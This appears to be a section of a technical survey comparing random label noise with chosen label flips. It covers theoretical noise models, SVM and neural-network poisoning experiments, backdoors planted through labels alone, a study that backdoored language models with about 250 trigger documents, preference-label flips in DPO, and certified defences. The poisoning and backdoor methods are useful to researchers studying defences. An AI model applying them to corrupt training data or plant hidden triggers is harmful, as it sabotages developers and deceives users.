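Massart noise, also called bounded noise, is slightly less regular than uniform noise. Each input x has its own flip probability η(x), which is unknown to the learner but never exceeds a limit η below one half. The correct label is therefore still the more likely one at every input, so a learner with unlimited data and computing time can recover the correct labels. In the equal-groups example, Massart noise with a limit of 5% flips no more labels on average than uniform noise at 5%, and the majority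 vote does at least as well.

Fewer flips can still make learning harder for an efficient algorithm. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for halfspaces under this noise, with an error of η + ε against the noisy labels. The best possible error is far below η if most inputs have a flip probability far below that limit. However, *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proved that no polynomial-time learner can get below a constant multiple of η on every distribution of inputs, even when the best possible error is almost zero.

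Their proof assumes that Learning with Errors, a problem that some cryptography relies on, is hard. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) had already proved a similar limit for statistical query algorithms without that assumption. Efficient learners of halfspaces can thus be left with an error of order η under Massart noise, as they can under chosen flips, but the obstacle under Massart noise is computing time rather than missing information.

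In agnostic noise, an adversary decides how labels will depend on inputs before the sample is drawn, and the labels can differ from the truth with probability at most η. The poisoner in the two-truths argument fits this model because he needs to know only the region A, not the sample. A poisoner who sees the sample before choosing which labels to flip produces "nasty classification noise". Blanc cites a recent proof that the two models are equivalent up to polynomial factors in the sample size and running time.

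Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn halfspaces under agnostic noise even slightly better than guessing if inputs may have any distribution. But for well-behaved distributions such as the Gaussian, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) show in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* that stochastic gradient descent reaches an error within a constant factor of the best possible if it minimises an S-shaped loss. This loss levels off for badly misclassified points, which limits the influence of any one wrong label.

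Convex losses, such as the one in logistic regression, do not level off. The same paper describes a single pattern of flips on Gaussian inputs that prevents every convex loss from achieving such a guarantee. The flipped points are those far from the origin, and a convex loss gives them more weight than it gives the same number of flips elsewhere. A poisoner who knows that the learner uses logistic regression therefore has a reason to choose outlying points.

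These results concern test error, and learning is harder when the learner must also be robust. Montasser and colleagues cite a proof that, under agnostic noise, learning a halfspace that is robust to input changes measured in Euclidean distance takes time exponential in 1/γ if the learner must output a halfspace.

Malicious and nasty noise let the adversary change inputs as well as labels. In malicious noise, he replaces a randomly chosen share η of the examples with any inputs and labels he likes. In nasty noise, he also chooses which examples to replace, after seeing the whole sample. The table lists the lowest test error that a learner can guarantee with unlimited data and computing time. Blanc gives or cites the values for the adversarial models.

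| Noise model | Who picks the examples | What changes | Deterministic classifier | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification | chance, at rate η | label | 0 | 0 |
| Massart | chance, at rates up to η | label | 0 | 0 |
| Agnostic or nasty classification | adversary | label | 2η | η |
| Malicious | chance, at rate η | input and label | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) |
| Nasty | adversary | input and label | 2η | 1.5η, or η if the learner knows the input distribution |

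At η = 5%, deterministic classifiers have a limit of 5.3% under malicious noise and 10% under nasty noise. Against the majority vote, the inserting poisoner reached 5% and the in-place poisoner reached 9%, close to these limits.

Blanc and colleagues found the same factor of two for a wider class of efficient learners, those whose output does not change when two copies of an input are added, one with each label. Majority voting has this property. If such a learner tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then for any constant c below 1/2, an efficient learner exists that tolerates nasty noise at rate cη. The factor of two is unavoidable if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

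Without that restriction, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large when the input distribution is known. A malicious adversary who contradicts a correct example leaves both versions in the data, so the learner can detect the contradiction, whereas a nasty adversary can overwrite the correct version. For learners that must work on every distribution, however, Blanc and colleagues proved that efficient learning under malicious noise implies efficient learning under nasty noise, with a somewhat larger error.

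Efficient algorithms can get within a constant factor of some of the limits in the table. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, studied halfspaces on log-concave distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian. For a target error of ε, no learner that outputs a deterministic classifier can tolerate a malicious noise rate above ε/(1 + ε). An efficient algorithm tolerates a rate that is a constant fraction of ε, using a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε in d dimensions.

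### Training that leaves wrong labels unfitted

Adversarial training is the practical method closest to the majority vote. It trains a network on inputs that an attack has altered, which penalises the network for labelling any point within ρ of a training input differently from that input's training label.

In the equal-groups example, perfect adversarial training amounts to a majority vote within each group. If a classifier gives one label to a whole group and its surroundings, only the training examples with the other label count as errors. If it gives different labels to different points in the group, all 20 examples count as errors, because each has a point within ρ that the classifier labels differently from the example. Giving the whole group its majority label therefore produces the fewest errors. Adversarial training would make random flips harmless here, but the poisoner could still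 capture nine groups.

Sanyal and colleagues found that robustly trained networks also fail to fit some of the wrongly labelled images in the standard versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The limits of the network or its training are a more likely explanation than the conflict between neighbours in the equal-groups example. Two training inputs can conflict only if they lie within 2ρ of each other, and few CIFAR-10 images appear to be that close at the usual radius. A flexible enough network could surround each mislabelled image with a small region of the wrong label. Limits of the network or its training do not guarantee that it will ignore any particular wrong label.

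Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted every label. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiment with two noisy MNIST images, stopping before the network memorised the wrong labels would have avoided most of the harm. But the method relies on the network learning the common pattern before the exceptions. If a poisoner flips 11 of the 20 labels in a group, the wrong label is the common pattern, and the network is likely to learn it first.

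Regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, can keep a learner from fitting every label, but this is not always enough for robustness, even when the noise is random. In Peng and Yang's regression simulations, the fit that did not interpolate withstood attack far better than those that did. But in some of the linear regression settings that Hao and Zhang studied, no penalty on the weights keeps both the ordinary and the adversarial risk small.

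A real network may fit some wrong labels and not others, so it falls somewhere between the first and last rows of the table for t. If the poisoner can predict which wrong labels the network will fit, he can make only those flips, while the random corrupter wastes many flips on labels that the network does not fit.

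## Experiments that compare chosen and random flips

Early comparisons of chosen and random flips used support vector machines. Their usual form allows some training examples to be misclassified so that the boundary can be simpler. Like the majority vote, it can therefore tolerate scattered wrong labels, so chosen flips should do far more harm than random ones.

### Test error of support vector machines

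Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, took 100 training points from each of two artificial two-dimensional datasets. A straight line separates the classes in one dataset and a parabola in the other. They flipped 20 labels, retrained the support vector machine (SVM) and measured its error on 800 correctly labeled test points. They tested a linear SVM, whose boundary is a straight line, and one with an RBF kernel, whose boundary can curve.

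The 20 points were picked at random, by distance from the original boundary, or with an optimiser. The optimiser searches for wrong labels that the retrained machine will fit well but the original machine fits as badly as possible.

| Pattern and machine | No flips | Random | Nearest to boundary | Farthest from boundary | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
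| Line, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabola, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabola, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

In the first row, random flips made the linear machine misclassify one more of the 800 test points, while the optimised flips raised its error rate above 20%. Random flips did more damage on the parabola, but the optimised flips still added four to nine times as much error.

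Flipping the labels of the points farthest from the decision boundary was often a good substitute for optimising the choice of flips. A support vector machine, like logistic regression, minimises a convex loss, so wrong labels deep inside a class influence the boundary most.

Xiao and colleagues also measured what share of the labels they had to flip to raise the error to 50%, the rate expected from random guessing, on ten real data sets. With 300 training examples, the linear machine reached that error after 37% to 48% of the labels were flipped at random, depending on the data set, or 17% to 43% when the flips were optimised. For the RBF machine, the ranges were 12% to 47% for random flips and 4% to 23% for optimised flips. Optimising the flips therefore reduced the number needed by a factor of up to 2.4 for the linear machine and between 1.9 and 3.7 for the RBF machine.

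These factors are much smaller than the gap in the first row of the table. Random flips do little harm at low rates but a great deal as the rate approaches one half, so the ratio of harm from chosen flips to harm from random flips is largest when the budget is small.

More training data helped the linear SVM mainly against random flips. On the letter data set, the share of labels that had to be flipped at random to reach 50% error rose from 36.7% with 100 training examples to 41.5% with 300, while the share needed with optimised flips stayed at about 19%. The majority vote behaves the same way. With the RBF kernel, both shares rose.

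The optimiser does not always find the best flips. On the dna data set, with the linear machine and 100 or 200 examples, random flips reached 50% error with a slightly smaller budget than optimised ones. There are about 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao and colleagues abandoned an exhaustive search after a month of computing. The best possible flips may therefore do more harm than these figures show.

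They also attacked a support vector machine that Biggio and colleagues had adapted to withstand label noise. It resisted random flips, but optimised flips still greatly degraded its performance.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues added stronger attacks in a follow-up *Neurocomputing* article, *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*. Flipping 20 of 200 training labels with the best attack raised the error of an SVM with an RBF kernel on the parabola dataset from 2.5% to 21.75%. The random flips in this test were the most harmful of ten draws, so the result for them overstates the harm of ordinary noise.

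They then tuned the machines by cross-validation on five real data sets. When they flipped 20% of the labels, the optimised attacks raised the error to almost 50%, while random flips hardly raised it to 30%. In all these experiments, the attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm completely.

### Flips chosen again at every step

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies distributed training, in which several computers each compute an update to a shared model and a server averages the updates. The attacker controls the labels of some examples, sees the current model before each update, and flips the labels that turn the average furthest from the direction clean data would give. For logistic regression, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this choice is the best possible for that single step, though not necessarily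 for the whole training run.

In the random version, the attacker flips the same number of labels but picks both the examples and their new labels without looking at the model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compared the two on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using logistic regression and a two-layer network and averaging over six runs. Flips guided by the model generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips. They plot the accuracies but don't tabulate them, so the direction of the gap is clearer than its exact size.

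The budget here limits the number of wrong labels in each step, and the attacker can choose new ones at the next step. An image can therefore be mislabelled in one step and correctly labelled in another, whereas an attacker who poisons a fixed training set has to choose all N flips in advance.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi split the attacker's budget into k, the share of examples whose labels he can change, and b, the share of those labels that he does change. To corrupt 10% of the labels, he could control a tenth of the examples and flip them all, or control every example and flip one in ten. The procedure assigns his examples at random, so with two classes, an attacker who flips every label he controls is making random flips, while one who controls every example can choose which labels to flip.

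This makes their test on MNIST zeros and ones a second comparison of random and chosen flips. For the same product of k and b, a larger k was often more damaging than a larger b. Their explanation is that a larger pool of examples is more likely to contain very harmful flips.

They also replaced the server's average with two rules that limit the influence of extreme updates. One takes the median of each coordinate, and the other takes an average after dropping the largest and smallest 10% of values. With a two-layer network and budgets from 5% to 45%, random flips consistently did less harm than guided ones under both rules. Guided flips did nearly as much harm as an established attack in which malicious computers can submit any update.

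El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi scaled every image to unit length in their main experiments. Without this scaling, a few inputs with large values can dominate the attacker's ranking, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi note that the attacker's advantage over random flips may then shrink.

### Small budgets against neural networks

Paleka and Sanyal remark that neural networks are surprisingly hard to harm by flipping a small share of the labels, and that poisoning and uniform label noise have comparable effects on test accuracy on some data sets. For the second point they cite *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022), which tested several attacks with a budget of 3% of the training set. The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points, and a negative number means accuracy rose.

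| Data and model | Rule-based flips | Older optimised attacks | Lu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 1.52 | 2.53 to 2.79 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.37 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.01 | −0.42 to 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.16 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

Lu and colleagues' own attack adds altered images with correct labels, so it flips no labels. The rule-based flips replace label y with 10 − y without using an optimiser to find the most harmful examples, so they resemble random noise more than flips a poisoner would choose. Taken literally, the rule leaves every label 5 unchanged, so slightly fewer than 3% of the labels may have been wrong.

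Results for random flips are consistent with this interpretation. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) describe their flips as an attack but draw both the examples and the wrong labels at random. On 8,000 MNIST images, flipping 5% of the labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.4 points. That is about half a point for each percent of wrong labels, as in Lu and colleagues' test. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost only 0.75 points with 20% of the labels flipped.

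If the rule-based flips stand in for uniform noise, Paleka and Sanyal's remark holds for the older attacks on MNIST networks, where neither the flips nor the attacks did much harm. It doesn't hold for the newer attack, which lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 35 times as much as the flips did. That factor is imprecise because a loss of 0.16 points is only 16 of the 10,000 test images.

Neither table of results includes a run with uniform noise or with flips chosen for their harm. The tables show that some poisoning attacks on networks do far more damage than unselected wrong labels, but they don't show how much a poisoner gains if he can only flip labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's two-layer networks are closer to that case, although their attacker can change his choices at every step.

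Lu and colleagues also found that two older attacks on a task with MNIST ones and sevens became less effective as the training set grew, even with the budget fixed at 3%. Results from a few hundred examples, like those for support vector machines, may therefore exaggerate the effect of the same share of chosen points in a large training set.

### Errors on one class

An attacker can concentrate label flips on one class to cause errors there while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound clips recorded at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7%. Relabelling 48 truck clips as cars raised the share of test trucks classified as cars from almost none to 95.7%, averaged over three runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

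The attack in Dahme mislabelled 48 truck clips, which is 0.5% of all the labels but 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. If 48 clips had been drawn at random from the whole collection, only one or two would have been trucks. Dahme did not test this, but so few wrong truck labels would be unlikely to have the same effect.

The attacker here chose only the class. Dahme picked the 48 clips within that class at random, so the attack needed no knowledge of the model. Flipping more labels did not make the attack more effective. It redirected 94.9% of the trucks with 96 flips and 95.7% with 192.

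The steady overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that always predicted "car" would be right about 84% of the time. If the clean network had recognised nearly all trucks, no longer recognising them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the clean network recognised few trucks, perhaps confusing them with buses, or gains on the other classes roughly offset the loss on trucks.

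### Backdoors planted by labels alone

A network with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose, and then it outputs the label the attacker wants. The usual way to create a backdoor is to add the trigger to some training images and change their labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) that wrong labels can be enough to create one, even if no training image contains the trigger.

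The method scores each training image by how useful flipping its label would be, then flips the labels with the highest scores. When the trigger was a pattern of faint waves across the image, this produced a significantly stronger attack than flipping labels picked uniformly at random or those with the lowest scores. A simpler ranking of the images did about as well as random selection, so the gain depends on choosing the right images. The method failed to produce a strong attack only when the trigger changed individual pixels.

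Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the wave attack on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flips, or 3% of the labels. A ResNet-32 trained on the resulting labels classified 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer, compared with 0.1% after training on clean labels. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 92.57% to 89.47%. In a dog-to-cat version of the attack, 94.7% of dog images with the trigger were classified as cats, compared with 6.1% after training on clean labels.

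Of the 1,500 flips in the truck attack, 1,297 relabeled images of trucks and 1,209 changed a label to deer. With random flips, both numbers would be about 150. The main experiments include no run with 1,500 random flips, so the evidence that choosing the flips matters comes from the earlier comparison by Jha and colleagues.

Dey and Islam also tested how well a defender can find the flipped labels by comparing each image's label with those of its 20 nearest neighbours. They measured how often a flipped image looks more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, where guessing gives 0.5. In the dog attack, the score was 0.967 when they measured distance with a public image model not trained on these labels. It dropped to 0.546 when they used the poisoned network's features. That network had learned to fit the wrong labels, so the flipped images no longer stood out from their neighbours.

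They then let the attacker make only those flips that would pass the neighbour check with the public model. In the truck attack, a loose limit that allowed up to 90% of the neighbours to disagree cut the success rate from 99.9% to 1.7%. Under a 50% limit, no truck labelled as a deer could pass the check, and the success rate was 0.2%. The dog attack weakened more gradually, because 265 dog images had enough cats among their neighbours to pass even the stricter limit. The attacker's gain from choosing flips therefore also depends on which flips a defender would let through.

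### Adversarial risk

None of these experiments measures adversarial risk after chosen and random flips at the same budget. They also don't include the preference data used to train language models, where a flip would mark the worse of two answers as the better one.

Test error is a lower bound on adversarial risk, so the test errors only partly show how much adversarial risk chosen flips add over random ones. For the linear support vector machine on the straight-line pattern, test error was 21.8% after optimised flips and 1.9% after random ones. The gap in adversarial risk at a positive radius could be larger or smaller than this 19.9-point gap.

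The backdoor experiments come closer to measuring adversarial risk. The wave trigger changes each pixel by at most 6/255, or about 0.024, which is within the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031. Every truck image that it causes the model to classify as a deer is therefore at risk at that radius. Trucks make up a tenth of the test images, so this one pattern puts about 10% of all inputs at risk after the chosen flips, compared with about 0.01% with clean labels.

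An attacker who tailors the change to each image may not need a backdoor. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with 10% random flips reached an adversarial error of 80% at a radius of 0.004, a sixth of the trigger's size. Chosen flips let the attacker use the same pattern on nearly every truck instead of computing a new change for each image. Adversarial risk does not capture this advantage, because it counts an input if any change within the radius causes an error.

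When random flips already put 80% of inputs at risk, chosen flips can add at most 20 percentage points. A direct comparison would need a smaller radius or budget to leave room for a difference. It would also need a network trained on clean labels as a baseline, because some of the vulnerability is not caused by wrong labels.

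## Which corruption model to assume

Uniform noise is the easiest corruption to test with because it needs only a noise rate and a random number generator. But testing a learner or a defence this way can overstate the harm from annotators' honest mistakes and understate the harm from an attacker.

### Mistakes on rare inputs

Annotators probably mislabel unusual inputs more often than typical ones, and a wrong label on an unusual input puts few nearby inputs at adversarial risk. Paleka and Sanyal's Proposition 6 is based on this idea. Inputs lie on a line in A common intervals and B rare ones, with B much larger than A. Each interval has length ½, with gaps of ½ between them. Each group has half of the total probability, divided equally among its intervals. The true label is 0 everywhere. One training set has uniform label noise at rate η. The other has flips at rate 2η in the rare intervals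 and none in the common ones, so both have the same expected number of wrong labels.

Suppose ρ is below ½ and each set has

m = (16A / (ρη)) · log(A/(ρδ))

examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the uniformly noisy set then has an adversarial risk of at least 1/8. This follows from the covering theorem if C consists of the common intervals, which hold half of the probability and which about A/(2ρ) balls of radius ρ/2 can cover.

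For the other set, consider the classifier that errs only at the mislabelled points. The density in the rare intervals is 1/B, so each wrong label exposes at most 2ρ/B of the distribution. There are about ηm wrong labels, which gives an adversarial risk of at most about

2ρηm/B = 32 · (A/B) · log(A/(ρδ)).

This bound tends to zero as B grows, but B has to be very large. With A = 10, ρ = 0.1 and η = δ = 5%, the training set has about 243,000 examples and the bound is about 2,400/B. It falls below 1/8 only with 20,000 or more rare intervals. The printed statement also needs a small correction. The range of inputs it gives for the flips includes the last common interval, but should start at the first rare one.

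The heavy-and-light example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. A hundred random flips confined to the light groups expose about 0.05 of the distribution, while 100 uniform flips expose about 0.52 and the poisoner's best 100 expose 0.545. Uniform noise therefore approximates the poisoner's effect well here, but it overstates the harm from mistakes on rare inputs about tenfold.

The relative difference shrinks as wrong labels accumulate. With 1,000 flips, the risk is 0.32 for errors in the light groups and 0.70 for uniform errors. With 10,000, the risks are 0.50 and almost 1, respectively. A few errors concentrated on common inputs can do more harm than the same number of uniform errors. Ten random flips among the heavy groups give a risk of about 0.33, compared with 0.20 for ten uniform flips. Uniform noise can therefore overstate or understate the harm, depending on where people make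 labeling mistakes.

### Labels from human annotators

Paleka and Sanyal looked for the effect in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, using labels that Wei and colleagues collected from human annotators. Each CIFAR-10 label is the majority vote of three people. About 9% of the human labels are wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100.

On each data set, they trained a ResNet34, a standard image network, to interpolation with the original labels, with the human labels, and with uniform noise at the same rate as the human errors. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent at a range of radii. Uniform noise led to more adversarial error than the human labels on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

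One study used memorisation scores to test whether the images people had mislabelled were unusual. An image's score is how much the network's loss on it increases when it is left out of the training set. A high score means the other training images do little to help the network classify it. In CIFAR-10, the images people had mislabelled had higher scores on average than the rest of their class.

This fits Proposition 6, but the evidence for the mechanism is weak. The proposition is about proxy risk, which is probably near zero on CIFAR-10 for both kinds of noise at the usual radius. If so, the difference between the networks must come mostly from how they fit the two kinds of wrong label.

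Human errors also differ from uniform noise in which wrong labels are chosen. An annotator is more likely to call a cat a dog than a lorry, whereas uniform noise picks every wrong class equally often. A network may need to distort its decision boundaries less to fit a plausible mistake than a random one. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the human pattern of confusions between classes but moving the errors to randomly chosen images.

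The memorisation scores have a similar weakness. A wrong label is hard to predict from other examples, so the comparison is informative only if the scores come from the original labels. Even then, a high score may mean that an image is ambiguous rather than rare. The experiment also covers only one architecture and two closely related image sets. It gives reason to doubt that uniform noise predicts the harm from real annotation errors, but it is not enough to estimate how inaccurate that prediction is.

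### A share or a number

Testing at a fixed noise rate means assuming that the number of wrong labels grows in proportion to the data. This is reasonable for annotators' mistakes. But an attacker who controls ten annotation accounts, or a few hundred web pages, can corrupt only a fixed number of examples, which become a smaller share of the training set as it grows.

Whether the number or the share of wrong labels predicts the harm depends on the learner. If the classifier interpolates, adding clean data does not reduce the harm from a fixed set of wrong labels. But if it takes a majority vote, a poisoner must corrupt a fixed share of the labels in the target region.

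Large language models appear to be closer to the interpolating classifier. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more training text for larger models. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

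The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed.

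Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in continued training of an existing model, where they varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, and in fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In both, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

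These experiments show that a low corruption rate is not evidence of safety. A test that randomly damaged the same share of documents would be unlikely to reveal the weakness, because it would not repeat one trigger 250 times. However, the attacks insert text rather than flip labels, and the experiments measure the response to a trigger rather than adversarial risk, so they do not show that a fixed number of label flips would be enough against a large classifier.

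### Attackers who see the sample

A threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker sees the training sample before corrupting it, as in nasty classification noise. An oblivious attacker knows only the distribution and must choose a corruption rule before the sample is drawn, as in agnostic noise.

In the equal-groups example, the adaptive poisoner flips one label in each group and reaches a risk of 1. An oblivious attacker must decide in advance which inputs will get wrong labels, up to a total probability of 5%. The best such plan treats all groups alike, so it gives an expected risk of 0.63, the same as random flips.

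When groups differ in size, the oblivious attacker does better than random flips. In the heavy-and-light example with a noise rate of 0.5%, or ten flips in 2,000 labels, the adaptive attacker reaches 0.50, the oblivious one about 0.32 and random flips about 0.20. Knowing the distribution therefore adds about 0.12 over random flips, and seeing the sample adds another 0.18.

A learner can remove most of the benefit of seeing the sample by collecting more data than it needs and training on a random part of it. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved this for a very wide class of corruptions. Take any learner that uses n examples, and let an adaptive attacker corrupt a larger sample of

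m = O( n⁴ · (log d)² / ε⁴ )

examples, from which the learner draws n at random. Then, for any yes-or-no test of the result, the adaptive attacker's best chance of producing a "yes" differs by at most ε from that of an oblivious attacker with the same corruption rate, facing the learner without this extra step. The test can be whether the adversarial risk exceeds a given level. The number d counts the versions into which the attacker can turn one example. For label flips with two classes, d is 2, so m does not depend on how many different inputs exist.

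The hard part of the proof is that an adaptive attacker can create patterns that no single oblivious attacker can imitate. If the data are fair coin tosses and half of them may be changed, an adaptive attacker can make every sample all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes. No fixed distribution of independent tosses produces this pattern, but a random choice between an "always heads" attacker and an "always tails" attacker does. Blanc and Valiant show that after subsampling, a random mixture of oblivious attackers can always closely imitate the adaptive one. At least one attacker in the mixture must then do as well as the mixture's average.

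The equal-groups example shows the effect of subsampling. Suppose the adaptive poisoner can flip 10,000 labels in a sample of 200,000 and flips 100 in each group. If the learner interpolates only a random 2,000 examples, the probability that they include none of a given group's wrong labels is about 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so the expected risk is again 0.63. If the learner interpolated all 200,000 examples, even random flips would bring the risk to 1.

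Subsampling helps more against a fixed number of flips. If 100 of 200,000 labels are wrong, a random sample of 2,000 contains only one wrong label on average.

The general guarantee is far from practical, since n⁴/ε⁴ is about 10¹⁷ for n = 2,000 and ε = 0.1. Some tasks unavoidably require more examples against an adaptive attacker than against an oblivious one. In one such task, given by Blanc and Valiant, an attacker deletes examples and the learner must estimate how many of k possible values occur. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs about √k examples if the attacker is oblivious and about k if it is adaptive.

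The result means that keeping the data set secret gives limited protection, and that an analyst with data to spare can often model the attacker as oblivious, which is simpler. It does not justify assuming uniform noise, because an oblivious attacker can still concentrate flips in one region and cause an error that more data cannot remove.

### Guarantees against any N flips

A defender can use a method that comes with a certificate instead of choosing an attack to test. For a given test input, the certificate is a number r such that changing r or fewer training labels cannot alter the prediction, whether the flips are chosen or random. Changes are counted from the training labels as they are, so honest mistakes made before the attack do not count towards r.

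One way to obtain such certificates uses random label flips as part of the defence. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a thought experiment: flip each training label with probability q, train a classifier, and repeat this for every possible pattern of flips. The prediction is the majority vote over the patterns, weighted by their probability. If an attacker has changed r labels, the random flips largely hide the difference, because the two sets of noisy labels have similar distributions. With two classes and a share p of the vote for the winner, the winner cannot change as long as

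r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / ( 2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q)) ).

With q = 10%, certifying 100 flips by this formula requires the losing share of the vote to be below about 10⁻¹⁵³. No practical number of trained classifiers could establish that, so Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate a bound on the vote instead. They use a linear classifier fitted by least squares, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. A standard probability bound then gives an upper limit on how often random flips push the sum across the decision threshold. The features must come from a source the attacker's labels cannot affect, such as unlabelled images.

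On CIFAR-10, this method classified half of the test images correctly, with a guarantee that up to 175 label flips would not change those predictions. On a smaller task, telling dogs from fish with 1,800 training images, Rosenfeld and colleagues changed more than 99% of an ordinary classifier's predictions with at most 23 flips, chosen separately for each test image. The smoothed classifier was guaranteed to be correct on 81.3% of images under the same attack.

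Certification lowers ordinary accuracy, which fell from 99.1% to 94.5% on MNIST ones and sevens. A higher q reduces the majority that a certificate requires, but it also makes the training labels noisier and the actual majority smaller.

A second method, from Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), splits the training set into separate parts using a fixed rule that ignores the labels. A classifier trained on each part casts one vote, so a flipped label can affect only the vote of the classifier whose part contains it. Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and for some input the winning class has 700 votes and the next has 100. Each flip can move at most one vote from the first class to the second, which reduces the lead of 600 by two. So 299 flips cannot change the result, whichever labels are flipped.

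The version for label flips certified at least half of CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 flips, though 300 flips are only 0.6% of the training labels. If the attacker could also insert or delete examples, the general version certified half of the images against only nine such changes. Certifying against more changes requires splitting the training data into more parts, which leaves fewer labelled examples for each classifier.

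Three hundred is also a conservative figure. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) points out that the older certificate treats each classifier as a black box and assumes that a single flip can always change its vote. Exact certificates for neural networks and ensembles built from them avoid this assumption. If every classifier in the example needed three flips to change its vote, the same lead would withstand almost 900 flips.

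### Ordinary predictions and adversarial risk

These certificates cover only the prediction at one exact input. They do not bound adversarial risk, which depends on the predictions at every point within ρ of that input.

The difference can be large. In the equal-groups example, an attacker can bring the adversarial risk to 1 with 100 flips, even if the classifier errs only at mislabelled training inputs. Its test error would then stay at zero however many labels the attacker flipped, so every ordinary certificate would be as strong as possible.

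*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting over partitions also protects against backdoors, because the certificate applies to inputs with the trigger too. But this protection assumes that the trigger would not have worked without poisoning. If a classifier trained on clean labels already errs on the altered input, the certificate only guarantees that poisoning won't change the wrong prediction.

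A partitioned ensemble could provide a certificate for adversarial risk if its members were robust. Suppose 700 of 1,000 classifiers provably give the correct label everywhere within ρ of an input. Each flip affects at most one classifier, so after 199 flips at least 501 still do, and the majority is right at every point the test-time adversary can reach. Such robust classifiers would be difficult to train, because with 1,000 parts each would have only 50 labeled CIFAR-10 training images.

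### Preference data

In the preference data used to train language models, a flip marks the worse of two answers as the better. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, derived guarantees for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training on such data. The guarantees hold for any choice of up to N flips.

Log-linear models score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, a flip changes the training gradient by a constant vector whose length is proportional to the distance between the two answers' features. Swapping the labels does not change this distance, so a defender can calculate how much harm each flip could do without knowing which labels are wrong.

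Their simplest defence removes the N pairs whose flips would have the largest effect. If there are n pairs and δ is now the largest effect among those that remain, the surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most Nδ/(n − N). Removing clean pairs adds another error. The sum of the two, divided by the curvature of the training loss, bounds how far the model's weights can move, provided that training stays within a limited region. This in turn bounds how much the model's answers can change.

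The guarantee fails if the defender's N is too low, and the defence discards useful data if N is too high. The guarantee limits the trained model's distance from the model that clean training would have produced. It does not certify individual predictions or adversarial risk.

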